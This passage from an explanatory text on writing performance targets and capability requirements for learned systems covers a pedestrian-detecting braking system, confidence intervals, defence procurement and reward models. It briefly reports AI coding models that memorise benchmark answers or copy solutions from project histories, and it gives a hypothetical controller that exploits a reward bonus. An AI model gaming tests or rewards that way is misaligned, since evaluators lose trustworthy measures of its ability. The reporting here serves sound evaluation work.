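The proportions are invented, but they are close to those in real test sets. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled the pedestrians in four collections of street pictures by age and gender, then ran eight publicly available detectors on the pictures. Of the 20,115 people with an age label, 591 (2.9 per cent) were children. One well-known detector, Faster RCNN, missed 5.24 per cent of the adults and 26.06 per cent of the children. Weighted by the number of people in each group, its overall miss rate was about 5.9 per cent, so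 it would meet a target of detecting 94 per cent of pedestrians despite missing about a quarter of the children.

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by 20 percentage points on average. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported clearly worse results for children. Li and colleagues think size may be the reason, since a child fills fewer pixels. They counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden from view, so the miss rates for everyone on those streets are probably higher. These were research models, and the results do not measure how any particular car on sale would perform.

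An average over conditions can also hide poor performance on one group. Across all the pictures, the detectors missed women 1.19 percentage points more often than men, a difference that was not statistically significant. At night the gap was 3.37 points, and six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) describes the overall miss rate as the figure researchers try to lower, but it also breaks detection down by pose and by how much of the person is hidden.

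The remedy is to set a separate target value for each group that matters, but this takes more data than it seems to. If 2 per cent of encounters involve children and the team collects encounters at random, it needs about 15,000 of them to get 299 with children. Deliberately looking for encounters with children usually takes less work, but then the average over the whole collection no longer estimates the system's average performance on the road.

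### How many trials are enough

The team uses 299 encounters so that an unacceptable detector is unlikely to pass by luck. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent, which is only just unacceptable, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05, and 299 is the smallest n that meets this condition.

> 0.99²⁹⁸ = 0.05004
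>
> 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.04954

So 299 encounters without a miss are enough to show a miss rate below 1 per cent, while 298 are not quite enough. For any other small limit p, the number needed is roughly 3 ÷ p, or about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1 per cent.

Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would fail this test about one time in four, because it would miss at least one person in 299 encounters. A larger test that allows some misses would fail good detectors less often. If the team allows one miss, it needs 473 encounters for the same confidence.

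Both numbers have to be fixed beforehand. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test with 299 encounters. If the team may repeat the test with new encounters, the chance that the detector passes within ten attempts rises to about 40 per cent. The target therefore has to specify what happens when the system falls short.

Often a team has only a few trials and some of them have gone wrong. Say the detector missed a wheelchair user in 4 encounters out of 20. The observed miss rate is 20 per cent, and the team wants to know which true rates are compatible with that. The formula in most introductory textbooks is

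> p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n )

where p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z a constant set by the confidence level (1.645 for 90 per cent). It gives a range from about 5 to 35 per cent. The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when there are few failures. With one miss in 20, the range extends below zero. With no misses it shrinks to a single point at zero, as if 20 good encounters had proved the detector perfect.

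The *exact interval* works directly with the probabilities of each possible number of misses. For k misses in n trials, its upper end p_U and lower end p_L are the rates that satisfy

> P(k or fewer misses in n trials, if the true rate is p_U) = α/2
>
> P(k or more misses in n trials, if the true rate is p_L) = α/2

where α is 0.10 for 90 per cent confidence. Above p_U, so few misses would be surprising, and below p_L, so many would be. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, works through the same numbers for 4 defective items out of 20 and arrives at 7.1 to 40.1 per cent. The range is lopsided, and its upper end is noticeably worse than the textbook formula suggests. (If there are no misses, the lower end is zero. When only the upper end matters, the team can put the whole of α there, which for 299 clean trials at 95 per cent confidence gives the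 limit of just under 1 per cent.)

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains that an "exact" interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate with at least the stated probability, whatever that rate is. Approximate intervals are shorter, but some achieve the stated probability only on average. Because exact intervals are wider, they need more trials to reach the same width. The extra trials seem justified for brakes, though perhaps not for a film recommender. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, compare four methods and stress that the margin of error should be judged against the size of the rate. A margin of one percentage point is good for a miss rate of 20 per cent but useless for one of 0.5 per cent.

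These calculations also show when a test set is too small to verify a target. One of the four collections that Li and colleagues used, from European cities at night, has 68 labelled children. If a detector found all 68, the result would establish with 95 per cent confidence only that its miss rate for such children is below 4.3 per cent, so the collection cannot be used to verify a 1 per cent target. Li and colleagues left fog and snow out of their analysis because the collections contained too few pictures of either.

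All of this assumes independent trials. The final test of SMIRK used 69,301 pictures of children, but the simulator offered only one child figure, and the pictures came from scripted scenarios in which that figure walked or ran along different lines. The pictures are good evidence about distance and angle, but as evidence about other children they are closer to a sample of one.

### Where the value comes from

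In principle, the choice of 1 per cent as the limit, rather than 2 or 0.1, should come from a *risk budget*. The people responsible decide how much harm they will tolerate from the whole system and divide that amount among its parts. Suppose that 100,000 times a year, a car in a fleet has somebody in its way and the driver does not react. If the authority that approves the cars will accept 100 collisions a year in these situations, the system may fail in 0.1 per cent of them. If the brakes, the lens and the controller are allotted half of that, the detector may fail in 0.05 per cent, and the team needs about 6,000 encounters without a failure to show that it complies.

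The first two numbers are the weak points, because nobody knows exactly how often drivers fail to react and someone has to formally approve the figure of 100 collisions. That may be one reason teams borrow values instead. The SMIRK team took their 93 per cent from an example in published guidance on safety arguments for machine learning, then confirmed by experiment that their detector could reach it. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it shows only that the target is feasible, not that a system meeting it would be safe.

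Another common source for the target is the system already in use. If the old detector misses 3 per cent of pedestrians, the new one should miss no more. This target is useful because people already have experience with the old system and can often run it on the new test set. But equal totals may hide a change in who gets hurt. For example, the old detector may have missed people in dark coats while the new one misses children, which makes the new one worse for children even if the total is unchanged.

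Human performance is the most tempting source for a target, because many people want to know whether the machine is better than a human driver. In section 4.3.2 of its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense objects to requirements that compare a system with humans or with an older system, such as "detects targets as well as humans" and "maneuvers as well as a legacy system". "As well" could refer to peak performance, average performance or a lower chance of performing badly, and it is unclear whether the machine must beat the best human or the average one. The department adds that AI makes the problem worse, because people vary a great deal, especially at the tasks AI is likely to be used for, while machines can change their behaviour after small changes in the surroundings that a person would hardly notice.

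The target "brakes as reliably as a human driver" is ambiguous, because an alert driver at noon and the same driver at two in the morning are different standards.

The objection is sound as far as the wording of targets goes, but the comparison with drivers is still useful, and the guidebook itself calls such requirements difficult to establish, not impossible. If a new braking system is worse than the drivers it is meant to help, people should know that before they buy it. The team can make the comparison first and write the target afterwards. It could put 200 drivers through the test encounters in a simulator, decide openly whether the typical driver or the best tenth is the standard, and use the miss rate it finds as the target. Anyone could then test the detector against that number without having to find 200 drivers again, though they could still dispute the team's choice of drivers.

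### Minimum and desired values

With a single target of 1 per cent, a detector at 0.99 per cent passes and one at 1.01 per cent fails, and the supplier has no reason to improve a detector that has passed. Buyers often state two values instead. In US defence procurement these are the *threshold*, the minimum the buyer will accept, and the *objective*, the level the buyer would like. Programmes set both for their most important requirements, which they call key performance parameters. For the braking system, the two values might look like this, with invented figures:

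| Measure | Minimum | Desired |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate for children | 1% | 0.2% |
| Miss rate for adults | 1% | 0.2% |
| Needless stops | 1 per 10,000 km | 1 per 100,000 km |

The supplier can weigh improvements between the minimum and desired values against their cost and against each other. A change to the detector that lowers the miss rate from 0.8 to 0.4 per cent but doubles the needless stops may be worthwhile if the stops still meet their minimum requirement. The buyer does not want to pay for improvements beyond the desired value.

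The Department of Defense expects AI to loosen this scheme. Its guidebook says that a fuller picture of a system's performance will allow trades between falling short of one threshold and exceeding another objective, provided the mission still succeeds. That makes sense for a learned component, since nobody can know at the start what it will be able to do. But a threshold no longer guarantees a minimum if a supplier can offset a shortfall with better results elsewhere, so the buyer should say in advance which values can be traded. In the table, needless stops might be tradable within limits. The miss rate for children should not be, especially in exchange for a better rate for adults, because children would be put at greater risk for other people's benefit.

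### How far to trust the test set

A target can have all six parts and still mislead if the test marks right answers as wrong. In 2026, the AI company OpenAI conducted two audits of benchmarks (public test sets with fixed scoring) for models that write software. The audits show how often a test can make this mistake, even when experts have checked it.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each consisting of a bug report from a real software project and the code from before the fix. The model has to change the code, and the change counts as a fix if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and dropping the bad ones. By early 2026, the best models solved about 80 per cent, and progress had slowed. A buyer might well have written "at least 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified" into a contract.

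OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work beyond what the description covered. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three.

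The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which were a selection of the hard ones, but it still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. If none of these could be solved from the description, a faultless programmer working only from the descriptions would score about 84 per cent, and nobody could reach 90 except by luck or by already knowing the answers. The problems and their repairs are public, and OpenAI found that each of the three models it probed, from three different companies, could reproduce details of some of them from memory. The 90 per cent target would therefore have favoured a supplier whose model had memorised more of the test.

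OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and panels of five software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

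This time some tests were too strict, while others checked too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent. Because the two kinds of fault push a score in opposite directions, nobody can correct it by adding a fixed allowance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

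The estimate of 30 per cent is uncertain. The reviewers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults among the other 445. OpenAI also sells models that these benchmarks rank, although in this case it was retracting its own advice. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who audited the whole set separately, puts the unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent, but it counts only tasks that are too vague or too strict. OpenAI's two reviews give similar figures, roughly 23 and 25 per cent, if they leave out the tasks whose main fault was a lenient test.

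Pictures of pedestrians have the same weakness. In the SMIRK tests, a report counted as correct only if the detector's box overlapped sufficiently with the true outline. Most of the false reports left after filtering were of children at long range whose boxes fitted badly, and braking for them would have been right. Labels also limit how strict a target can be. If the labellers overlooked or misplaced 1 per cent of the pedestrians, the test cannot distinguish a detector that misses 0.5 per cent from one that misses 0.1 per cent.

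The SMIRK team took two precautions that other teams could copy. They kept the final test pictures from the developers and had engineers from a different company run the test, and they used the child figure only in that test, so the detector had never seen it. A team with real pictures should also review the cases in which the detector and the label disagree, as OpenAI did with its failed problems. It should check a random sample of the cases in which they agree as well, because the labeller and the detector can both miss a person in a dark coat.

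## Choosing between a fixed target and a capability requirement

The manufacturer of the braking system can order a detector in two ways. It can send suppliers a target, such as late reports in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters with children, and accept any detector that meets it. Or it can ask for a detector that recognises children early enough for the car to stop, and have people judge what each supplier delivers. Real orders usually mix the two methods, but it helps to compare them separately first because they fail in different ways.

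### Seven criteria

| Criterion | Favours a fixed target when | Favours a capability requirement when |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking | A measurement that others can repeat captures what matters | A test would capture only part of it, and experts can see the rest |
| Enforceability in a contract | The parties may end up in court | They expect to work together for years and have agreed who settles disputes |
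| Comparability between suppliers | All of them offer the same kind of product | Their products work in different ways |
| Room for better solutions | The buyer knows which solution works and needs it to fit other parts | Nobody knows yet what will work best |
| Resistance to gaming | The test cases are secret, fresh and close to real use | Suppliers know the test or can influence it |
| Cost of judgement | The same decision comes up many times | Only a few decisions will ever come up |
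| Tolerance of change | The surroundings will stay much the same | The surroundings, the system or its use keep changing |

Checking a target takes little skill once somebody has built the test. If a supplier reports a miss rate of 0.8 per cent, the manufacturer's engineers can run the same detector on the same recordings and should get the same figure. To check "early enough for the car to stop" without a target, reviewers have to choose the encounters themselves and decide whether a child half hidden by a rubbish bin counts, and they will sometimes disagree. Ball's annotators agreed more often when the question was narrower, so a list of narrow capabilities removes some of this disagreement.

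A numerical target also makes disputes easier to settle. A court can see that 1.3 is more than 1, while deciding whether detection was "early enough" might take days of expert evidence, and neither side could predict the result. But the buyer must also pay a supplier whose detector meets the target, even if the test recordings contained no wheelchair users and the detector misses them all. No contract can cover every situation (economists call contracts with such gaps incomplete), and a broader clause would at least give the buyer grounds to object.

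A numerical target excludes better solutions only if it measures something specific to one design. A car manufacturer comparing three camera systems can test them on the same pictures and rank them the same day. It cannot include a fourth firm's radar in that test, because radar does not read pictures. The manufacturer could instead set a target for the whole car, such as stopping in front of a moving dummy in 99 runs out of 100. That test works for any sensor, though each run costs far more than testing on a picture.

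Capability requirements are usually harder to game than fixed targets, because reviewers can reject a trick that nobody foresaw. But a supplier can still mislead reviewers by choosing the route for a demonstration drive or hiding failures in a long report. The supplier also knows better than the buyer what an improvement would cost, so under a vague requirement it can claim that anything further is too expensive. It cannot use that argument against a fixed limit of 1 per cent. A fixed target tested on secret cases, newly drawn from real traffic, may well be harder to game than a requirement judged by a panel that depends on the supplier's own account.

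The requirement "any person in its way" covers scooter riders as soon as rental scooters arrive in a town. Test set A does not include them until someone collects the pictures, and until then a detector can pass without recognising a single rider. A fixed target, however, lets engineers compare this year's detector with last year's, which they can't do with two panels of reviewers if the second panel was stricter.

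### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice between *rules*, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, and *standards*, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of this choice, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when somebody gives the law its content. Legislators who write a rule work out in advance which speeds are acceptable, while a standard leaves a court to work this out afterwards for the drivers who come before it.

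Rules therefore take more work to write, because the legislators have to investigate before anyone has acted. Applying a standard takes more work, because drivers have to guess what a court would think and the court has to decide each case afresh. If millions of people do the same thing every day, one investigation takes less work than millions of guesses. If something happens rarely, or differently each time, investigating every variant in advance would be wasteful. Kaplow adds that people can more easily find out what a rule requires, so they are more likely to follow it.

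A performance target resembles a rule and a capability requirement resembles a standard, which makes it possible to compare their costs. Suppose that a target costs 100 units to write and 1 unit each time somebody applies it. A capability requirement costs 10 units to write and 4 each time. These figures are invented. For n decisions, the totals are

> target: 100 + n
>
> capability requirement: 10 + 4n

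and they are equal when 90 = 3n, so at 30 decisions. Below 30 the capability requirement is cheaper, and above 30 the target is.

A "decision" here means judging whether one version of a system passes. A manufacturer that chooses once among three bidders makes three decisions, which cost 103 units with a target and 22 with a capability requirement. If the winner then retrains its detector every week and the manufacturer checks each new version, it makes 52 decisions in a year, which cost 152 units with a target and 218 with a capability requirement. Frequent retraining therefore seems to favor targets.

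But the target also has to stay valid for enough decisions to justify the work of writing it. Suppose that new streets, sensors or uses force the manufacturer to write a new target after every 25 decisions, while the capability requirement stays the same. The target then takes 4 units of work per decision to write and 1 to apply, a total of 5, so it never becomes the option that takes less work. Learned systems come out in many versions, which favors a fixed target, but people also keep putting them to new uses, which favors a capability requirement.

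Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates the question of how precise a law is from the question of when its content is decided. This distinction helps answer the common complaint that targets are blunt. A single number for all pedestrians can hide a detector's failures on children, but a manufacturer could instead set twelve numbers in advance for twelve groups of people. These would take more work to write, but they would still be a target. A requirement that "the detector works safely" leaves everything to later judgement and is no more precise than the single number.

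The calculation leaves out the cost of wrong decisions. At 60 decisions, the target costs 160 units and the capability requirement 250, a saving of 90. If the target lets through one bad detector that the reviewers would have stopped, and recalling the cars costs more than 90 units, the target becomes the more expensive choice. The reviewers also make mistakes, so the comparison depends on the difference between the two error rates, which is rarely known.

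A bigger omission is that suppliers adapt to the target. The calculation assumes that the same systems come up for decision under both forms, but suppliers read the target before they build anything. Kaplow points out that people adapt their conduct to a rule they know, which is an advantage as long as the rule describes what the legislators want. A driver who knows the speed limit can comply only by driving more slowly, which is the purpose of the limit, but a supplier that knows test set A can collect pictures just like those in it and spend nothing on wheelchair users. The supplier need not intend any harm, since its engineers may simply keep whichever version scores best. After 60 rounds of this, the score may have risen a great deal with hardly any improvement in the car.

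### American defence purchasing

The US Department of Defense has probably run the longest practical trial of both forms. From 2003 it set requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). *Requirements*, Defense Acquisition University's guide for the department's buyers, describes the sequence. A first document stated a gap in what the forces could do, in terms of the mission and without referring to any particular system. Officials then compared possible solutions and wrote a second document for the chosen one, with key performance parameters. Once a military board approved that document, the programme office copied the parameters word for word into its baseline, the agreement on cost, schedule and performance that governs full development.

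So every programme began with something like a capability requirement and turned it into fixed targets. Officials could still change the parameters afterwards, but a steering board had to review every change to the requirements.

In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Department of War Acquisitions & the Integration of Requirement Readiness Levels*, Mannino and Smith (2026) argue that this happened too early. They cite government auditors who found that the second document took 24 months on average to complete, and that major programmes took 8 to 11 years to deliver a first usable product. By then the parameters may no longer suit the war being fought. In Ukraine, for example, both armies flew drones by radio until each learned to jam the other's signals. From mid-2024 Russian forces used drones that trail an optical fibre, which jamming does not affect. The United States had meanwhile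 developed versions of its TOW anti-tank missile that replaced the guidance wire with a radio link. A parameter that required a radio link would have excluded physical links just as they became useful again.

They also compare two missile programmes, drawing on a 2020 study by Mortlock. The Joint Common Missile had rigid parameters that the developers had to meet in a single step, and the department cancelled it. The Joint Air-to-Ground Missile had requirements staged over time, and it succeeded. This fits the argument, but two missiles are too few to separate the effect of staged requirements from differences in money, technology or luck. Mortlock also surveyed acquisition professionals, who generally preferred the staged approach, but only 31 took part.

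Mannino and Smith also cite a 2020 audit by the department's inspector general, which covered ten programmes that bought equipment for special operations forces. In six of them, the buyers had not verified that the equipment met its requirements. Those six programmes had 29 key performance parameters, and testers had checked only six of the 29 before the troops received the equipment. In one case the only proof was a contractor's email saying the equipment had "worked great". Mannino and Smith take this as a reason for continuous feedback from users, which might have helped. But nobody had measured most of these targets, so the audit provides little evidence about whether fixed targets are too rigid, and broader wording would have been even easier to leave unchecked.

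The thesis studies a drone that a naval special operations unit was considering, not machine learning, and the published version leaves out all the performance figures because they are secret. Its useful observation about domain assumptions is that a drone that suits a user on land may not suit one at sea, who has to launch it from a ship and protect it from salt water, even though both asked for the same kind of surveillance. Mannino and Smith propose a nine-level scale for how mature a requirement is, on which the same drone would score lower for the user at sea. They have not tested the scale on a real programme from start to finish.

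### The Capability Needs Statement

The department had already begun to move software out of the old procedure. In 2020 it set up the Software Acquisition Pathway, which is exempt from JCIDS, and in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made it the preferred route for all software development. A programme enters the pathway with a draft Capability Needs Statement. *Digital Engineering to Improve the Quality of a Capability Needs Statement* (Schenker, 2026) quotes the official definition of this document as a "high-level capture of mission deficiencies" or of improvements to existing abilities. The statement should be shorter than ten pages and give enough information to define various software solutions.

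The programme reviews the statement at least once a year, usually after a *value assessment*, which measures how much the software delivered so far has been worth to its users. Under the pathway, a programme should also show that its software works for operational use within a year of first committing money to development. Schenker recommends dividing each capability into a core that everyone agrees on and improvements that can wait. A fighter aircraft might first get a basic radar and later the ability to detect small drones. If the sponsor insists on everything at once and the money runs out, the aircraft may end up with an arbitrary selection of the improvements.

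According to Defense Acquisition University's *Define Capability Needs*, a Capability Needs Statement has sections on the operational setting, the capabilities needed, links to other systems, the management of requirements, and "performance attributes". The last section can include numbers, so the statement is not a pure capability requirement. The important difference from the older documents is that people expect to change it.

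Programme offices have struggled to write the new form. O'Hearn, Smith and Creel (2026), in *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness*, describe teams that pasted an old requirements document into the new template, with all the detail the pathway was supposed to avoid. Other teams wrote too little, and left out needs such as reliability that engineers must know before they choose a basic design. The pathway also requires a written agreement on how users will take part, and some programmes made this agreement with people too far from the daily work to know its needs. They do not give figures for how common these problems are. Like Schenker, O'Hearn and colleagues work at the Software Engineering Institute, which helped develop the pathway, so they are well informed but have a stake in its success.

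Soon afterwards, in a memo of 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Steve Feinberg ordered the department to abolish JCIDS, the older procedure, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025). They wanted to identify needs faster, involve industry earlier and connect requirements to budgets. The order gave officials 120 days and let the individual services set their own requirements again after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The joint board that used to approve requirement documents must now rank the most important operational problems each year.

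The order, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is public in a copy dated 7 November 2025. The Department of Defense has also used the name "Department of War" since September 2025. The order mainly changes who sets requirements. It requires the services to review their own procedures and give buyers more freedom to trade performance for speed, lower cost or newer technology, but it does not stop the services from fixing key performance parameters as early as before. Mannino and Smith, who welcome the reform, object that it does not specify how feedback from users will reach the people who write requirements.

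### What a flexible process leaves out for learned systems

A flexible requirement only helps if its writers know what to ask for. In June 2026, Lugo and Davis examined this for the Software Acquisition Pathway in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* They invented a programme to buy a learned system that recommends military targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, with a human making the final decision. For comparison, they invented a second for a conventional flight planner. They followed both through the planning phase and asked whether the official documents gave a programme office usable instructions on data, testing, security and traceability, upkeep, and human oversight.

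For the flight planner, the ordinary guidance was generally sufficient. For the learned system, Lugo and Davis describe the pathway's direction on training data, retraining triggers and drift (the decline in performance as conditions move away from the training data) as "weaker or absent". Their detailed ratings, which also cover the supplementary guidance, are less critical, with the guidance on testing rated as explicit and the other four matters as partly covered.

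The documents still have important gaps. They call for monitoring after purchase but set no performance threshold below which a system must be retrained or reapproved, so a programme office might treat a retrained model as a routine software update. They also tell buyers to secure rights to data, but don't tell them to specify label quality or track dataset versions. Similarly, if the manufacturer of the braking system asks for a detector that recognises "any person" but never obtains the training pictures, it may be unable to have another firm retrain the detector when the scooters arrive.

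Both programmes are synthetic, and one analyst assigned all the ratings, with no second reviewer. The study is evidence only about what the documents contain, and a capable programme office may well fill the gaps. None of these works compares what programmes delivered under fixed parameters with what they delivered under Capability Needs Statements, so the defence record is a better guide to how each form goes wrong than to which one produces better systems.

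### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses the open form. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain all three throughout their use. In Kaplow's terms, this is a standard. A number would have been hard to set because the article covers both systems that sort job applications and systems that help diagnose illness.

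However, the article requires providers to declare their system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use, so a customer or an authority can check the figures. It remains open whether the declared level is "appropriate", and a provider could choose a measure that makes its system look good. Under the article, the European Commission is also to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually make "appropriate" more definite.

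None of this binds providers yet, because an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 would not apply directly to the braking system.

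### A procedure for choosing

A buyer can work through the choice in five steps.

1. Write the capability requirement first, even if a target will decide in the end. Without it, nobody can tell whether the target measures the right thing.
2. Propose a target and look for the cheapest way to meet it without meeting the requirement. If a detector that ignores children would pass, add a limit for children and try again. If people keep finding new ways, the target should not decide alone.
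3. Estimate how many decisions the target will serve before someone has to rewrite it. With the invented costs above, it needs to serve at least 30 or so to pay for itself.
4. Find out who would judge a capability requirement. They have to be competent, independent of the supplier and available each time. If there is no such person, an imperfect target may be the better choice.
5. Ask what a wrong approval would cost. If people could die, neither a score nor an expert's impression is enough without the other.

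A fixed target alone is suitable for something like the time the detector takes to process one picture, which is easy to measure and leaves little to argue about. A capability requirement alone suits an early prototype, built to find out whether radar helps at all. (A comparative target, such as "brakes as reliably as a human driver", looks like a compromise between the two but only postpones the choice of a number.) For most of the braking system, the steps lead to a mixed form, in which a capability requirement has targets attached that people can revise. With invented figures, it might look like this:

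| Part | Content | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability requirement | The detector recognises children of every age early enough for the car to stop | The manufacturer, with the consent of the approval authority |
| Current target | Late reports in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters with children aged 3 to 12, with 95 per cent confidence | The manufacturer's safety team, once a year or after a collision |
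| Expert review | Independent reviewers examine every miss and a random sample of successes, and may add encounters of their own | The manufacturer, with the consent of the approval authority |

The last column matters because people who can revise a target can also lower it when a supplier struggles. The safety team should be free to tighten the target for future versions but should need the authority's consent to relax it. The team also should not change the target during a test, because the supplier would not know what it has to achieve.

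The contract can then make the supplier's payment depend on the target, because both sides can check it and a court can enforce it. Whether the detector goes into cars depends on the capability requirement. If the supplier meets the target but the reviewers then find that the detector misses children in pushchairs, the manufacturer pays for the work, keeps the detector off the road and orders an improvement under a new target. It is reasonable for the manufacturer to bear this cost, because it wrote the target that left out pushchairs.

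The mixed form needn't cost much more than a target alone. Suppose the manufacturer writes both parts for 110 units, applies the target to all 60 versions and has experts fully review every tenth one. The total is 110 + 60 + 6 × 4 = 194 units, compared with 160 for the target alone and 250 for the capability requirement alone. The saving depends on reviewing only six versions, so a fault that first appears in the eleventh version could stay on the road until experts review the twentieth. The manufacturer can shorten that gap by choosing versions for review by how much has changed, and by always reviewing a version whose score has improved suddenly.

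## Turning a requirement into a training objective

The manufacturer now has a capability requirement and a target for it. The detector must recognise children of every age early enough for the car to stop. Whoever turns these into a training objective has to settle every case the requirement left open, and often does so without noticing.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A 2013 experiment shows that even a numerical requirement can leave many cases undecided. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute. They asked 52 programmers, working separately, to each write a program that counted the speeding violations and issued mock tickets. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

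The programmers had the same task and the same data, but the law did not define what counts as one offence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensor takes one reading a second and a driver is 3 km/h over a 50 km/h limit for a minute, under it for a second, and then 3 km/h over again for another minute. A program that treats each reading over the limit as an offence issues 120 tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch over the limit as an offence issues two, and one that tolerates 5 km/h over the limit issues none. All three are defensible interpretations of the speed limit.

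Nobody had needed to settle this before, because a police officer with a speed gun takes few readings and lets small excesses pass. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that lawmakers write such laws assuming, without saying so, that they will be enforced with leniency and discretion. In the experiment, the car exceeded the limit on hills even with cruise control set exactly to it, so the strictest programs would have punished a driver who was trying to comply.

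The programmers had no legal training, so lawyers might have disagreed less. But the problem also occurs in regulations written for machines. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines rules for tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, and finds them often unclear, which leaves programmers to decide what is legal. It suggests writing such laws as precisely as mathematics, or even making the program the official law. Making the program the law would end the ambiguity, but it would also make any bugs legally binding.

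### Six ways to encode a requirement

A braking system raises similar questions, such as whether stopping a hand's width from a person counts as a success. The common ways of encoding a requirement differ mainly in who answers these questions and how much of the answer reaches the learner.

| Encoding | What people write | What the learner receives | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | A label for each picture | Pictures, labels and a loss | Why a label is right, and how bad each error is |
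| Hand-written reward | A formula that scores actions or their results | A number after each action | Anything the formula does not price |
| Reward model | Choices between two outcomes | A score predicted from those choices | The raters' reasons, and who disagreed |
| Written principles | A description of good behaviour in prose | Corrections or comparisons based on a model's reading of the prose | What the writers meant, where the model reads it differently |
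| Rubric | A description of each level of quality | A grade, sometimes with a list of faults | Qualities that no level describes |
| Machine-checkable policy | Conditions in code | A verdict on each condition, or examples that passed | Whatever code cannot check |

When engineers express a requirement as labelled examples, the labellers decide the cases it leaves open. The detector is trained on their labels, not on the instructions they followed. If two labellers disagree about whether a person in a doorway is in the car's way, their labels contradict each other and the detector learns something in between. Engineers can restore some of the information the labels leave out by weighting the loss. For example, if they multiply the term for every picture of a child by five, missing a child raises the loss five times as much, but someone has to justify that choice of weight.

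A hand-written reward suits a component that acts over time, such as a controller that learns how hard to brake. It might receive −1,000 for hitting someone, −1 for a needless stop and −0.1 for each second of delay (invented figures). Such penalties are hard to set even for trivial events. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats a remark by other researchers that it is difficult to choose a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The paper also points out that a reward can both define the task and give hints that speed up learning. These two uses can conflict. A small bonus for slowing down near pedestrians may help the controller learn sooner, but if the bonus is too large, the car will linger beside bus queues to collect it.

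### Learning a reward from comparisons

Few people could write a formula for a comfortable stop, but most passengers could watch two recordings and say which stop they would rather have sat through. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat assistants, begins with choices like these. Engineers use them to fit a *reward model*, a function r that scores outcomes so that the difference between two scores predicts which outcome people will choose. The usual formula goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

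> P(people prefer a to b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Engineers fit r by lowering

> L = −(1/N) Σ log P(people prefer the outcome they chose)

over N comparisons. They then train the system itself to produce outcomes with higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler variant that leaves out the separate reward model and trains the system on the comparisons directly.

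Suppose 70 out of 100 passengers prefer stop a. Training then sets the two stops' scores about 0.85 apart. The gap would be the same whether all 100 passengers were nearly indifferent or 30 of them had bad backs and found stop a unbearable. The scores also have no zero point, since adding 10 to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. The model can therefore be used to rank two stops, but it cannot be used to judge whether either is good enough.

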